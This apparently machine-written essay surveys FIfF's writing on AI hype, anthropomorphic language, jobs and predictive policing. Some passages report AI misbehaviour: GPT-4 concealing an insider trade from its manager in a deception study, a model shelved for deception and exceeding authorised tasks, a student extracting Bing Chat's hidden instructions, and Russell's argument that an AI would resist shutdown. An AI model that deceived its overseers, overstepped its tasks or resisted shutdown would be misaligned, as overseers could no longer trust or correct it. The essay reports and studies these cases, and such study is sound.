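# FIfF on artificial intelligence, AI hype and automated decisions

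## What FIfF is and how it came to write about AI

The Forum InformatikerInnen für Frieden und gesellschaftliche Verantwortung (FIfF, "Forum of Computer Scientists for Peace and Social Responsibility") is a German association of people who work in or with computing and concern themselves with its effects on society. It has about 700 members, an office in Bremen and a quarterly journal, *FIfF-Kommunikation*, with a print run of 1,200. Outside the field it is best known for opposing military computing, including autonomous weapons. Its members have also written a lot about civilian AI, especially since 2019.

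About 200 computer scientists founded FIfF in Bonn on 2 June 1984. Most of them came from the peace groups that had formed at West German universities since the late 1970s, according to its brochure *Digitalisierung – Frieden – Verantwortung* (2021). NATO had begun stationing new medium-range nuclear missiles in Western Europe in late 1983. The groups feared that machines might trigger a strike automatically, and had campaigned under the slogan that computer scientists warn of programmed nuclear war. They had also struggled to get the profession to discuss a constitutional complaint against computerised early-warning systems, and they wanted a place for such debates, modelled on the American group Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility. Their grievances already included AI because, by FIfF's account, the military's money and wishes determined how AI, programming languages and software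 engineering developed until well into the 1980s.

FIfF was also concerned with automation and jobs from the start. Two days after the founding, the newspaper *Frankfurter Rundschau* reported that the members wanted to face their responsibility for automation and for the jobs it destroys. Stefan Hügel, FIfF's chair, opens his editorial in FIfF-Kommunikation's anniversary issue, *40 Jahre FIfF* (2024), with that passage. A 1984 text by Klaus-Peter Löhr, quoted in Streibl (2009), supports the newspaper's report. Löhr wrote that computer scientists had to prove their sense of responsibility in automation and data protection as well. Forty years on, Hügel takes a milder view than the founders, writing that automation still destroys old jobs but also creates new ones.

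### Weizenbaum and ELIZA

FIfF counts Joseph Weizenbaum (1923–2008) among its founders. Weizenbaum was born in Berlin and fled the Nazis with his family as a boy. He became a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where he published ELIZA, a program that held typed conversations in English, in 1966. Its most famous script imitated the kind of psychotherapist who mostly repeats a patient's remarks as questions.

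In the sample conversation that Weizenbaum published, a woman types that her boyfriend made her come here, and ELIZA answers, "Your boyfriend made you come here." The program produced this reply without any representation of what a boyfriend is. It searched the sentence for words on a ranked list, such as "my" or "mother". Each listed word had templates that split the sentence into parts and put some of them back together in a new order, changing "my" to "your" and "me" to "you". If the program found no listed word, it went back to an earlier remark or used a stock phrase asking the user to go on.

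Weizenbaum had expected ELIZA's trick to be obvious, but his secretary, who had watched him build the program for months, asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it alone. Some psychiatrists began to discuss automated therapy. Computer scientists later used the term "ELIZA effect" for the tendency to credit a program with understanding because its output resembles human speech.

In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he drew two conclusions that are easily confused. The first is that people attribute understanding to computers on very slight grounds. The second is that some decisions call for human judgement, and a computer should not make them even if it could. The stories about ELIZA are anecdotes, and they support only the first conclusion. They don't show whether a later, very different program understands anything. The second conclusion is a moral one, so it doesn't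 depend on how capable machines are.

FIfF has named two awards after Weizenbaum. At its 2025 conference in Vienna, it gave the Weizenbaum medal to Dietrich Meyer-Ebrecht, a long-standing member, for his work on peace and social policy, and the Weizenbaum student prize to two theses on the sustainability of information technology. FIfF-Kommunikation's *Digitaler Humanismus für eine techno-öko-soziale Transformation der Weltgesellschaft* (2026) documents the conference. In it, the media artist Ting-Chun Liu, one of the prizewinners, summarizes Weizenbaum's warning that the danger lies in our inclination to trust technology too much and question it too little.

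### From rules to language models

ELIZA is a rule-based AI. A programmer writes down what the machine should do in each kind of case, and the machine applies those rules. Anyone who can read the rules can find out why it gave a certain answer. But it fails, or falls back on a stock phrase, in cases nobody foresaw.

In machine learning, the programmer supplies examples and a measure of error. A procedure then repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside a model until its output on the examples comes close to the right answers. Given enough emails that people have marked as spam, the model will sort new ones, although nobody has written rules describing spam. It also reproduces the mistakes and prejudices in the examples.

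A neural network is one kind of model that can learn in this way. It consists of simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs (*x*) by adjustable numbers called weights (*w*), adds up the results and another adjustable number (*b*), and passes the sum through a fixed function (*f*) to the next layer. Its output is *f*(*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *b*). Training changes the weights. A large network has billions of them, so inspecting them one by one will not reveal a rule like the ones Weizenbaum could have pointed to in ELIZA.

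A large language model, or LLM, is a very large neural network trained on text. Given the beginning of a text, it computes a probability for every possible next piece (a word or part of a word). The system picks one according to those probabilities and repeats the process with the longer text. Companies also train the model further, for instance on human ratings of its answers. ChatGPT is the best-known product built on such a model. Unlike ELIZA, an LLM has no list of keywords and no templates, and it can do vastly more. But with both, the person at the keyboard sees fluent sentences and nothing of the process behind them.

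### AI in the journal

The journal took up the social side of algorithms before the present wave of AI. In issue 2/2017, Britta Schinzel, who later sat on FIfF's board, asked who is to blame if algorithms are not. AI became prominent in 2019, when the German government had a new AI strategy and the Bundestag, the federal parliament, had a commission of inquiry on AI made up equally of members of parliament and outside experts.

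Hans-Jörg Kreowski, a computer scientist in Bremen and a member of FIfF's board, spoke to one of the commission's working groups on 6 May 2019. The group had asked him to speak for twenty minutes on external security, so *Ein kurzer Einblick in die Arbeit der Enquête-Kommission Künstliche Intelligenz* (Kreowski 2019) is mostly about weapons, but his general argument also applies to civilian systems. He says software has always been faulty and hard to understand because the demands on it grow faster than the methods for building it improve. AI makes this worse, he argues, since most of its techniques are opaque and their effects are hard to predict. He attributes its recent successes with speech and images to old statistical methods that began to work once computers were fast enough and had enough storage. These methods work only where a great many suitable examples exist, so he asks anyone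 proposing a new use whether the data for it exist at all.

The opacity remains, but the point about data has weakened because an LLM trained on general text can now handle many tasks without a specially collected set of examples. Kreowski's impression that most of the military plans, apart from autonomous weapons, were wishful thinking was outdated within five years. In issue 2/2024 of FIfF-Kommunikation, Hügel wrote of AI systems marking targets in Gaza.

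Kreowski thought the commission was serious, though burdened by party positions. But it met largely behind closed doors and so, in his view, wasted the chance for a broad public debate. FIfF held its own debate that November at a conference in Bremen titled "Artificial intelligence as wonderland". In the invitation, FIfF mocked the wonders that politicians and business seemed to expect from AI, and the specialists who encouraged them.

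More articles on AI followed in issue 2/2022. After ChatGPT appeared at the end of that year, AI took up much more space in the journal. The theme of issue 4/2024 was AI "between euphoric expectations and dystopian scenarios". Issue 3/2025, FIfF-Kommunikation's *KI, Arbeit, Bildung, Frieden* (2025), covered AI, work, education and peace. The editors had ChatGPT draw its cover in the style of Mondrian and printed the prompt. The next issue, FIfF-Kommunikation's *Big Tech und drumherum* (2025), was about big tech companies and their owners, and included an article on why the image of an AI arms race is dangerous.

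In issue 1/2026 Markus Reinisch, a schoolteacher in Bavaria, asked why so many people now look to AI for progress. He drew on Zygmunt Bauman, Andreas Reckwitz, Armin Nassehi and other sociologists who have described societies that no longer believe in progress or cannot agree on where it should lead. Reinisch argued that technology companies fill this gap with a story in which AI improves life generally, including social and political life, but only if the state stops regulating and gets rid of institutions that stand in the way. He pointed to DOGE, the body through which Elon Musk cut back the American federal administration in 2025. He added that the promised future is largely made of the past, because the models learn from data that people left on the platforms of the 2000s and 2010s. Here he took up Schinzel's remark of 2017 that automation reduces the future to what can be inferred from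 the past.

He grants that parts of AI may well be innovative and that acting on unchecked output may work in industrial automation. But it does not work in a school, where learning consists of checking, comparing, interpreting and arguing with others. He says that in a crisis people want to know how progress can be shaped, who may take part, and why social change sometimes doesn't happen.

This is persuasive as an account of a sales pitch, however good the systems are, since a very capable machine can come with the same political programme. It is weak as an account of the systems themselves, because Reinisch cites theorists and no measurements. He relies on the philosopher Roberto Simanowski for the idea of "model collapse", the loss of variety when models train on text that other models wrote. Experiments do show this loss where machine text replaces human text, but much less of it where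 machine text is added to human text. Schinzel's remark fits software that forecasts from old records, but it is a rather poor fit for a program that searches for new solutions and tests them. Reinisch also wrongly says that Chris Anderson started "longtermism" for the web in 2004. That year Anderson, then editor of *Wired*, described the "long tail", the market for goods that each sell a few copies. Longtermism is a later and unrelated doctrine about our duties to future generations.

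The same issue carries an article by Sophia Robyn Merchant that another publication had turned down. It had wanted a success story. Merchant had gone to a developers' congress to learn to program with AI tools, and wrote that she ended up with code that more or less worked but that she could barely understand. In their editorial, the editors treated the rejection as an example of how hype arises. The article describes one programmer's experience, and Hügel expects more of the tools. In his letter to members in the June issue, FIfF-Kommunikation's *Digitale Souveränität* (2026), he writes that AI, for all the criticism and doubt, will probably bring massive changes in how people develop and use software. He worries about a few billionaires with authoritarian politics controlling it, and wants decisions about how people will live to be made independently of their interests. In the same issue,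 FIfF announced that number 3/2026 would return to the subject of education, focusing on AI and digital media.

### Who speaks for FIfF

These texts do not all carry the same authority. FIfF speaks as an association in the statements it issues or co-signs. In November 2025, for example, it was one of 127 organisations that protested against the Digital Omnibus, a European Commission package to loosen the rules on data protection and AI. It has also co-signed a statement on facial recognition. Members can adopt statements at their general meeting too.

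Editorials come next. Hügel or a theme's editors sign them "for the editorial team", and the editorials show what the people who run the journal find important and how they interpret the articles they print. Hügel's regular letter is harder to place because he writes to the members as their chair, but under his own name and sometimes in the first person.

Most of the detailed argument about AI is in signed articles in FIfF's journal, FIfF-Kommunikation. According to a notice in every issue, the journal is committed to FIfF's political aims and values, but signed articles give the author's opinion. The editors reserve the right to reject contributions in exceptional cases. A published article can therefore be taken as broadly in sympathy with FIfF's aims, but not as a FIfF resolution. The journal doesn't mention Reinisch holding any office in FIfF. Kreowski does hold one, but still spoke to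 the Bundestag's commission in the first person.

The distinction matters most with Rainer Rehak, who has written more of FIfF's case against AI hype than anyone else. FIfF-Kommunikation (2020) lists him as deputy chair, and he held the same office in June 2026, although the organisers of a conference that month, Bits & Bäume (2026), introduced him as co-chair. He is a researcher by profession. The programme of the 2019 conference gave his affiliation as the Weizenbaum Institute for the Networked Society in Berlin, which is named after the same person as FIfF's awards but is otherwise a separate body. He publishes his scholarly papers on AI under his own name, and FIfF-Kommunikation has reprinted some of them. A deputy chair's views surely carry weight in an association of 700 people, but they become FIfF's position only where FIfF adopts them.

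## The case against AI hype

Rehak thinks that people misjudge AI largely because the field describes its machines in human terms, and that these terms influence what officials buy and permit. He made this argument in a 2021 essay collection, and FIfF-Kommunikation reprinted the chapter in 2022. A later paper extends the argument from single words to stories that AI decides, lies, takes jobs, or may save humanity or wipe it out.

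### How words leave the laboratory

Rehak (2021) grants in *The Language Labyrinth* that every science borrows everyday words. In physics, "work" means the transfer of energy by a force that moves an object, and physicists don't confuse this with the everyday meaning. When AI researchers tell each other that a network "learns" or "recognises", they likewise know which procedure they mean. But press officers, journalists and researchers in need of funding also use these words with people who don't know the technical meaning. Those people assume the ordinary meaning and mistake a loose comparison for a description. An official who believes that a system "understands" cases has little reason to keep it out of schools, courts or decisions on social benefits, and companies will be eager to sell it for those purposes. According to Rehak, some people spread such language because they believe it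 and others because they profit from it, and the same person may have both motives.

Rehak's first example is Deep Dream, which Google presented in 2015. Engineers took a network that could sort pictures, gave it random noise and gradually altered the noise until the network classified it as, say, a banana. The results were mostly psychedelic, but they gave some idea of the patterns the network responded to. Rehak objects to the name, to the phrase "Inside an artificial brain", and to Google's statements that the network "interprets" pictures and learns like a child, but not to the technique itself. He argues that journalists and writers of executive summaries relied on these texts more than on scientific papers, and that the words therefore reached politicians' briefings, think-tank papers and management magazines. He can cite Google's blog for the original wording, but he names no briefing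 that repeated it and no decision that followed, so his account of how it spread is a plausible guess.

The second example is a 2018 crash in California, in which a Tesla drove into a parked police car while its "Autopilot" was on and the driver was not watching the road. Rehak found in Tesla's manuals that the name covered several driver aids, including lane assistance, adaptive cruise control and automatic high beam. He argues that if Tesla had called it "assisted driving", very few people would have expected the car to drive itself. One crash can't prove that, but a survey supports him. In 2019 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body, surveyed about 2,000 drivers on what they thought was safe to do with five such systems, telling them only the names. For "Autopilot", 48% thought it was safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with at most 33% for each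 of the other four. "Assisted" would be wrong for Waymo's robotaxis, which now carry passengers with nobody at the wheel. "Automated", the word Rehak prefers in his later paper, suits them better.

Rehak concedes that established terms will not disappear from the laboratory. His advice is for hearings, journalism and work across disciplines, where he wants experts to avoid technical terms with a much wider everyday meaning, human verbs that aren't even technical terms, and expressions from science fiction. He offers these substitutes:

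| Usual word | What it implies in people | Rehak's replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | Motives, teachers, other learners, a culture | Changing or improving the configuration |
| Recognition | Attention and a grasp of context | Detection |
| Remembering | Living through an event again, and altering the memory | Implicitly stored in the configuration |
| Action | Intention and meaning | Movement or response |
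| Decision, judgement | A conscious choice that could have gone otherwise | Calculation |
| Communication | Two parties who each know that the other means to communicate | Indication or signalling |
| Intelligent | Perception, consciousness, intentions | Automated |
| Agency, autonomy | The ability to drop or change one's own goals | None; he would discard both words |

"Calculation" is the most useful of these. Reporting that the software calculated a score and the office refused the benefit, rather than that the system decided, shows readers who refused it. "Changing the configuration" is worse than the word it replaces because it also covers an engineer ticking a box in a menu, so it doesn't distinguish machine learning from ordinary programming. Rehak also contrasts human memory with the retrieval of accurate copies of stored data. That describes a hard disk, but a neural network generally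 keeps no such copies, as his own phrase "implicitly stored" suggests.

Kreowski and Hügel (2022), who edited the issue that reprinted the chapter, share his complaint. In *Künstliche Intelligenz*, they write that choosing the word "intelligence" for a new science in the 1950s was a stroke of advertising genius and an enormous presumption. Writing about five months before ChatGPT appeared, they also thought that the hype in the media was already fading a little.

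In the same issue, Klaus Heß (2022), a founding member of FIfF who had advised works councils for thirty years, gives another reason why people accept such language. He argues in *Je künstlicher die Intelligenz, desto weniger intelligent* that experience at work shapes people's view of AI more than scientific debates do. Employers have reduced many jobs to steps that a machine can handle, which makes the people who do them seem replaceable. If Heß is right, better wording alone will change rather little.

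### The neuron count

Rehak argues against comparing artificial networks with human cognition partly because they differ in scale. He writes that the brain has some 100 billion neurons, each connected to 7,000 others on average, while artificial networks have hundreds or thousands of neurons with tens or hundreds of connections each.

This was wrong by a wide margin when he published it. AlexNet, the image classifier that Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton presented in 2012, had 650,000 neurons by their own count. GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI described in 2020, has 96 layers, each with a row of 49,152 units. Those rows alone contain 96 × 49,152 = 4,718,592 units. Each unit takes 12,288 inputs, more than the 7,000 connections Rehak gives for a neuron in the brain. Rehak (2022) repeated the claim unchanged a year later in FIfF's reprint of *The Language Labyrinth*.

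The brain still has about 20,000 times as many neurons as GPT-3 has units in those rows, and a living neuron is far more complicated than a weighted sum. But Rehak also inferred from the comparison a huge difference in what networks can do. He allowed that the difference might be one of scale rather than principle, but saw no sign of this changing soon. It had been changing for a decade, so this part of his argument fails.

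His argument about meaning doesn't depend on the count. Adjusting weights involves no classmates or boredom, whether the network has a thousand units or a trillion. That is still a good reason not to assume that a network's "learning" includes everything the word implies about a child.

### Zeitgeist AI

*AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise* (Rehak 2025) expands *Zwischen Macht und Mythos* (Rehak 2023), a German essay published on a sociology website. Rehak wrote the longer English version for a conference in Athens on fairness and accountability in computing. FIfF-Kommunikation reprinted it in September 2025, and Hügel's editorial summarised it without endorsing or disputing it. Rehak discusses about a dozen stories about AI, including claims that it predicts the future, is neutral or can optimise society without politics. He thinks these stories matter because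 they limit what people can imagine when they design, buy or regulate AI.

He calls the loosest use of the term "Zeitgeist AI". It can cover statistics, apps, robots, the internet or digitalization in general, and it lets a speaker sound modern without saying anything definite. He cites a 2022 report to the Bundestag on AI in public administration, according to which projects often carried the AI label although they ran on conventional software. The German essay also cites a 2019 news report that 40% of Europe's "AI startups" did not use AI.

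This criticism holds up well, and it applies to critics of AI too. In 2023, Hügel's *Mein Leben wird ganz wunderbar* presented the Austrian employment service's scoring of jobseekers as a case of bias in AI. The score came from logistic regression, a statistical method decades older than the present boom, and Rehak lists automated job placement among the things people indiscriminately call AI. But machine learning textbooks also teach logistic regression, so even a careful speaker will find it hard to say what counts as AI.

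Rehak responds to this vagueness by dividing AI into two classes. Domain-specific AI does one kind of task, and he says every existing system undoubtedly belongs here, including language models. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, would learn and think independently and would also have motives, emotions and consciousness. This scheme is less helpful than it looks because it doesn't capture most of what people want to know about a new system, such as how many kinds of work it can do unaided. Rehak illustrates the narrowness of current systems with a cooling program that can't put together a playlist and an image generator that can't do regression analysis. A single chatbot can now help with both tasks, but his scheme still classes it as "domain-specific" because nobody has shown that it is conscious.

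### Agency, lying and responsibility

Under Rehak's strict definition, an agent has intentions of its own, an internal representation of the situation, the possibility of a different outcome, a moment of conscious decision and, ultimately, responsibility. He argues that AI systems get their goals from outside and return the same output for the same input unless developers build in random choice, as they did with ChatGPT. If the results are unsatisfactory, manufacturers and operators adjust the system as they would any tool. Describing the machine as an independent agent therefore diverts attention from the company or authority that uses it for its own purposes.

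Rehak treats lying the same way. A liar knows the truth and deliberately says something else, and a con artist knows who he is and pretends to be someone else. In his view, current AI can do neither, nor can it manipulate anyone strategically, because it has no motives and no model of the other person. Its statements may be false, but he thinks complaints should go to the organization that deploys it.

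Other definitions of agency require less. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), the philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed that a thing has beliefs and goals if we can reliably predict its behaviour by ascribing them to it, whether or not it is conscious. Someone who assumes that a chess program wants to protect its queen will usually predict its moves better than someone reading its code. Rehak would call this mere behaviour, and he can reserve "agency" for something richer. But then his conclusion follows from his definition, and we can't use it to predict how independently a system will behave once it has a task and access to other software.

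Rehak also says that intention and internal representation are entirely absent, but the claim about representation is doubtful. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li and colleagues trained a small language model only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. They could then read the board position from the network's internal activity. When they altered that activity to represent a different position, the model's predicted moves changed accordingly. Rehak's claim that results are primarily "design decisions", including randomness and errors, is also strained. Developers choose the data and the measure of success, but they often have to test a model to discover what habits it has picked up.

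Some of those tests concern deception. *AI Deception* (Park and colleagues, 2023) defines it as the systematic inducement of false beliefs to achieve some outcome other than the truth. Researchers can look for this without settling what a machine knows. Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn tested for it in 2023 by having GPT-4 manage a simulated share portfolio. They gave it an insider tip about a merger, although its manager had said that insider trading was unacceptable. The model often traded on the tip, wrote in its private notes that it should conceal this, and gave the manager another explanation, which would have misled a real manager.

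Such results now affect what companies release. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it because it fell short in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Reuters (September 2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, relayed that the problems included more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. A developer who took "AI cannot lie" as a finding about behaviour might not have looked for these problems.

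Rehak's conclusion about responsibility holds despite these objections because it doesn't depend on the machine lacking agency. He compares the questions AI raises with those that arose when organizations began to use cement, differential equations or sniffer dogs. A sniffer dog perceives, wants things and makes choices, yet the police are responsible for where they take it. A Canadian tribunal reasoned similarly in February 2024. Air Canada's chatbot had wrongly told a customer that he could apply for a bereavement fare after his flight, and the airline in effect argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and ordered Air Canada to pay. Rehak leaves open the harder problem of how to divide responsibility when one company trains a model, a second builds it into a product and a public office uses the product.

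### Who takes the jobs

Rehak says that executives, not AI, take work away from people. They decide that cutting posts, automating or relocating would be more profitable. Politicians can change the laws and economic conditions under which executives make these decisions. Describing AI as a force of nature helps those who sell it and employers who can pay frightened staff less.

He has two further objections to the story of mass unemployment. The first is that it would be good if machines took over repetitive, strenuous or dangerous work, so people should ask who is affected and what part paid work should play in society. The second is that jobs almost never disappear suddenly. He says moderately and even well-paid jobs gradually give way to a few lucrative ones and many badly paid or insecure ones, with little effect on the unemployment rate.

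For this gradual change he relies on works from 2018 and 2022, which could hardly have measured the effect of chatbots. Studies from 2026 support him in part. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (August 2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the most AI-exposed jobs was 19% below that of their peers. The Banque de France (October 2026), in *Generative AI*, reported that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but total headcount had not discernibly fallen. Canada's statistical office, however, found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, and youth hiring there also fell in jobs with little exposure, according to *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (Head Topics, November 2026).

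These figures show no mass unemployment. If AI is behind the gaps, it has mainly hurt people looking for their first job, a group Rehak leaves out when he describes jobs as changing gradually. As he would insist, somebody does decide not to fill a vacancy, though that person is even harder to identify than one who signs dismissals. But managers can leave a post empty only if the software does enough of the work, and competitors who use it may leave them little choice. Rehak's point helps to show whom to hold to account and which rules to change, but it doesn't help to estimate how many jobs will be lost.

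Other FIfF authors are equally concerned about people who keep their jobs. Heß describes software that assigns tasks, times calls and plans breaks, and he wants employees to have a say in how their firms use it. Hügel adds that employers can now rate individual workers using biometric and location data.

### Neither salvation nor extinction

Rehak expects neither a good AI that saves humanity nor an "uncontrollable, thus evil" superintelligence that wipes it out. He argues that no AGI exists and that there is no reliable evidence that current computers could produce one. The supposed milestones keep changing, from beating the world chess champion to writing text. He suspects that business interests and science fiction sustain the idea, and he would rather discuss surveillance, exploited data workers, military uses, energy consumption and the power of a few companies.

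His definition of AGI includes consciousness and emotions, so he can easily maintain that AGI doesn't exist, but that settles little about whether AI is dangerous. His source for the lack of evidence is a news report in *Nature* about a quarrel over a theory of consciousness. The usual argument for extinction risk doesn't depend on a machine being conscious or evil. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that a machine pursuing almost any goal has a reason to prevent people from switching it off, since it couldn't then achieve the goal. To be dangerous, it would need skill at planning and the means to act. FIfF's readers could find a review of Russell's book in the same issue as Rehak's chapter on language.

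Hügel devotes more space to the warnings. His 2023 article, first published in a civil-rights journal, quotes the physicist Stephen Hawking at length. Hawking feared that an AI better than humans at designing AI would improve itself ever faster and displace them. Hügel also quotes a one-sentence statement from 2023 that called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and an open letter in which more than 30,000 people asked for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. He writes that it would probably be unwise to ignore the possibility Hawking described, even if one may dismiss him as alarmist. He cites the philosopher Hans Jonas, who wanted people to act only in ways compatible with the permanence of genuine human life on earth, and adds that this principle would have to take effect before people lose control. Hügel considers the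 risks to civil rights and data protection reason enough to act, even without the prospect of AI replacing humanity, and calls for an early-warning system that is not left to a few large platforms.

FIfF reprinted this article in December 2023, in FIfF-Kommunikation's *Wissenschaft für den Frieden* (2023). In a letter to members seven pages earlier, Hügel and Rehak accuse prominent signatories of the extinction statement of cleverly diverting attention from AI's actual dangers. Their list of dangers closely follows the one in Rehak's German essay of the same month. The article and the letter don't strictly contradict each other, since a real risk can also serve as a distraction, but they leave readers with different advice about how seriously to take the risk of extinction. Some later evidence contradicts the charge of distraction. In survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States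 and Britain, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) found that headlines about existential risk did not reduce concern about AI's immediate harms. However, they tested the public, and politicians with a crowded agenda may react differently.

One of Hügel's examples shows why Rehak's warnings about language are still useful. A student in Munich got Microsoft's Bing Chat to reveal its internal instructions. The chatbot later called him an enemy, apparently after picking up published reports of the incident. Hügel asks whether this is already a primitive form of self-awareness, and later writes that the chatbot seemed to put its own continued existence above the user's. A hostile sentence is weak evidence of self-awareness or of such a priority. Bing Chat could search the web, so it could have received the reports about the student as ordinary input.

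Hawking's scenario has better support elsewhere. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised that work, but AI that helps to build better AI is no longer science fiction, which is where Rehak places the contest of "human versus machine".

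Legal responsibility is the strongest part of Rehak's case, but it has a limit. A tribunal can make an airline compensate a customer, but after a large enough catastrophe there may be nobody left to sue. Companies would have to meet their duties beforehand, by testing a model and withholding it if it fails. Rehak does say that the controllability of these systems needs watching, and that suitable methods and regulations have long existed but lack political support. That is largely true of data protection and product liability, but methods for predicting what a very capable model will do after release are much newer and not yet reliable.

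## Predictive policing and other automated decisions

Rehak uses predictive policing to attack the idea that AI can predict the future. He grants that statistical systems find patterns in old data and can project them forward. He argues that this can work for weather because physical laws govern it, but that society has no such laws. A projection from social data is therefore a true prediction only if the future exactly repeats the past in the data. In his view, the enthusiasm for predictive policing software rested on the mistaken idea that crime can be predicted by location, much as earthquakes are. He adds that the results were of little practical use. In some cases fewer than one percent of the predictions were accurate, and in others the software reproduced racism by pointing disproportionately to Black neighbourhoods.

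### One town in New Jersey

The accuracy figure comes from a single town, Plainfield, New Jersey, which has about 54,000 inhabitants. Rehak cites the *Wired* version of The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023), an investigation of Geolitica, a program better known by its earlier name, PredPol. The reporters obtained 23,760 predictions for 25 February to 18 December 2018, about 80 a day. Each prediction specified a type of crime, a square about 500 feet wide and a police shift of just over eleven hours.

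The reporters discarded the 129 predictions where officers had visited the square, because a patrol might have deterred a crime. They compared the other 23,631 with crime reports and counted a prediction as correct if the type, place and shift all matched. Fewer than 100 were correct, or under half a percent. The rate was 0.6% for robbery and aggravated assault and 0.1% for burglary. Plainfield suited this test because its police said they never used the software to direct patrols.

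But the rate is a poor measure, because Plainfield had only 336 reports of the relevant crimes in those ten months. Even if each crime had fallen into exactly one square, just 1.4% of the predictions would have been correct. A comparison with randomly placed squares is more useful. The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) enlarged the software's squares to 600 feet to allow for errors. Plainfield covers about six square miles, so by a rough calculation the robbery and assault squares covered an average of 2% of the town over the ten months. They contained 20 of the 139 incidents, or 14%. The burglary squares covered a little over 3% and contained 8 of 116 burglaries, or 7%.

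The Markup called the software slightly better than blindly throwing darts at a map. It did about twice as well as random guessing for burglary and about seven times as well for robbery and assault. Random guessing is easy to beat because crimes cluster, so an officer with the addresses of last year's crimes would also do better. The police chief of Elgin, Illinois, which also used the program, wrote in 2019 that many of her officers thought they could make similar predictions from experience.

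### Laws or regularities

Earthquakes are an awkward example for Rehak. They obey physical laws, but seismologists can't predict when and where the next large one will strike. They can, however, use statistics from earlier quakes to forecast how the rate of aftershocks rises after a quake and then declines. Some of the researchers behind PredPol adapted such a model to crime, because burglars often return to a neighbourhood where they have recently succeeded.

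Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, divide a city into squares 150 metres wide. For each square they calculate the expected rate of crime, *λ*, at time *t*:

*λ*(*t*) = *μ* + Σ *θω*e^(−*ω*(*t* − *tᵢ*))

Here *μ* is the square's long-term rate, and the sum runs over all earlier crimes in the square, at times *tᵢ*. Each crime adds an amount that is largest immediately afterwards and then fades at a speed set by *ω*. *θ* is the average number of further crimes that one crime sets off. The model only requires that some places go on having more crime than others and that one crime raises the risk nearby for a while. It does not require a law of human behaviour.

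To test the model, the researchers compared it with professional crime analysts, with each side marking twenty squares per shift. In Kent in England and in one division of the Los Angeles police, 1.4 to 2.2 times as much crime occurred in the model's squares as in the analysts'. In three Los Angeles divisions, officers then received either the model's map or the analysts' map each day, chosen at random, and did not know that there were two kinds. From 510 days of data, Mohler and colleagues estimated that patrols using the model's maps reduced crime by an average of 7.4%. The estimate relates crime to the time officers spent in the squares, so it is not simply the difference in crime between the two kinds of day. The effect of the analysts' maps was less than half as large and not statistically significant.

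The R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing, Part 6* points out that several members of the team had a financial stake in PredPol. It also cites a randomised trial of a different model in Shreveport, Louisiana, in which the research organisation RAND found no meaningful drop in property crime.

German evaluations found modest effects too. Police in Stuttgart and Karlsruhe tried PRECOBS, a program that raises an alarm when a burglary looks like the first of a series. Gerstner evaluated the trial after its first winter, 2015–16, and concluded in *Predictive Policing* (2019) that forecasting worked to a certain extent but that the preventive effects were moderate. The state's data protection commissioner read the evaluation more harshly, reporting hardly any positive effects in *Big Data bei der Polizei* (LfDI Baden-Württemberg, 2017).

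In a second trial in 2017–18, this time a random draw decided whether an alarm went out to local patrols. Gerstner and Dohse (2023), in *Predictive Policing als Instrument zur Prävention von Wohnungseinbruchdiebstahl*, found no statistically significant difference in a simple comparison of the two groups. After they controlled for police presence, the distance to the nearest main-road junction and the location of the first burglary, each forwarded alarm was associated with 0.29 fewer follow-up burglaries, compared with an average of 0.42 after alarms that were not forwarded. This result is fragile because it controls for police presence, which is how an alarm could prevent a burglary. Police in Stuttgart spent about 79 hours of duty on each alarm. If the average effect held there, preventing one burglary took about 270 hours of police duty, and some burglars may just have gone elsewhere.

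The criminal police office of North Rhine-Westphalia (Landeskriminalamt NRW) built its own system, SKALA, despite starting from a doubt much like Rehak's. Its *Abschlussbericht Projekt SKALA* (2018) quotes the sociologist Wolfgang Streeck, who wrote that social processes always have more possible explanations than cases. The office found that burglary was often three to four times as likely in the forecast neighbourhoods as elsewhere in the same police district. It chose not to calculate hit rates because a patrol that prevents a burglary makes a correct forecast count as a miss, and because the rate depends on the size of the area and the length of the forecast. Both objections also apply to comparisons between Plainfield and anywhere else. But the office was evaluating its own product, and its best formula hardly outperformed a plain count of past burglaries once staff had redrawn the neighbourhood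 boundaries.

Useful prediction therefore needs stable regularities rather than fixed laws, and Rehak's condition that the future must be exactly like the past is too strict. But regularities can weaken. Burglaries in Germany rose for years and then fell steeply from about 2015, as they did across Europe, so PRECOBS had fewer burglaries to predict. The better argument against such software is that it gives the police little information they could not get from a list of old cases, and acting on its predictions takes a lot of their time.

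### Choices in the data

Rehak's charge of racial skew has broader support than his accuracy figure. Gizmodo and The Markup's *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* covers 38 American jurisdictions. The fewer white residents an area had, the more likely PredPol was to predict crime there. The program used only the type, place and time of crimes in police records, and no data about residents. But in the United States, Black, Latino and poorer victims report crimes more often than white and richer ones, so two areas with the same amount of crime can get different forecasts. If extra patrols then record more offences in one of them, its next forecast rises again, so the software can keep sending police to the same people even if it predicts reports accurately.

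Rehak argues more generally that nobody can record everything, so every dataset reflects what somebody considered worth recording. His example is the value of the damage. To illustrate with invented numbers, a residential district might have 40 burglaries a month costing €1,500 each, and a financial district five frauds costing €400,000 each. Software that counts crimes would rank the residential district first, by 40 to 5, while software that adds up damage would rank the financial district first, by €2 million to €60,000. Both rankings are correct, and more data would not show which one the police should use.

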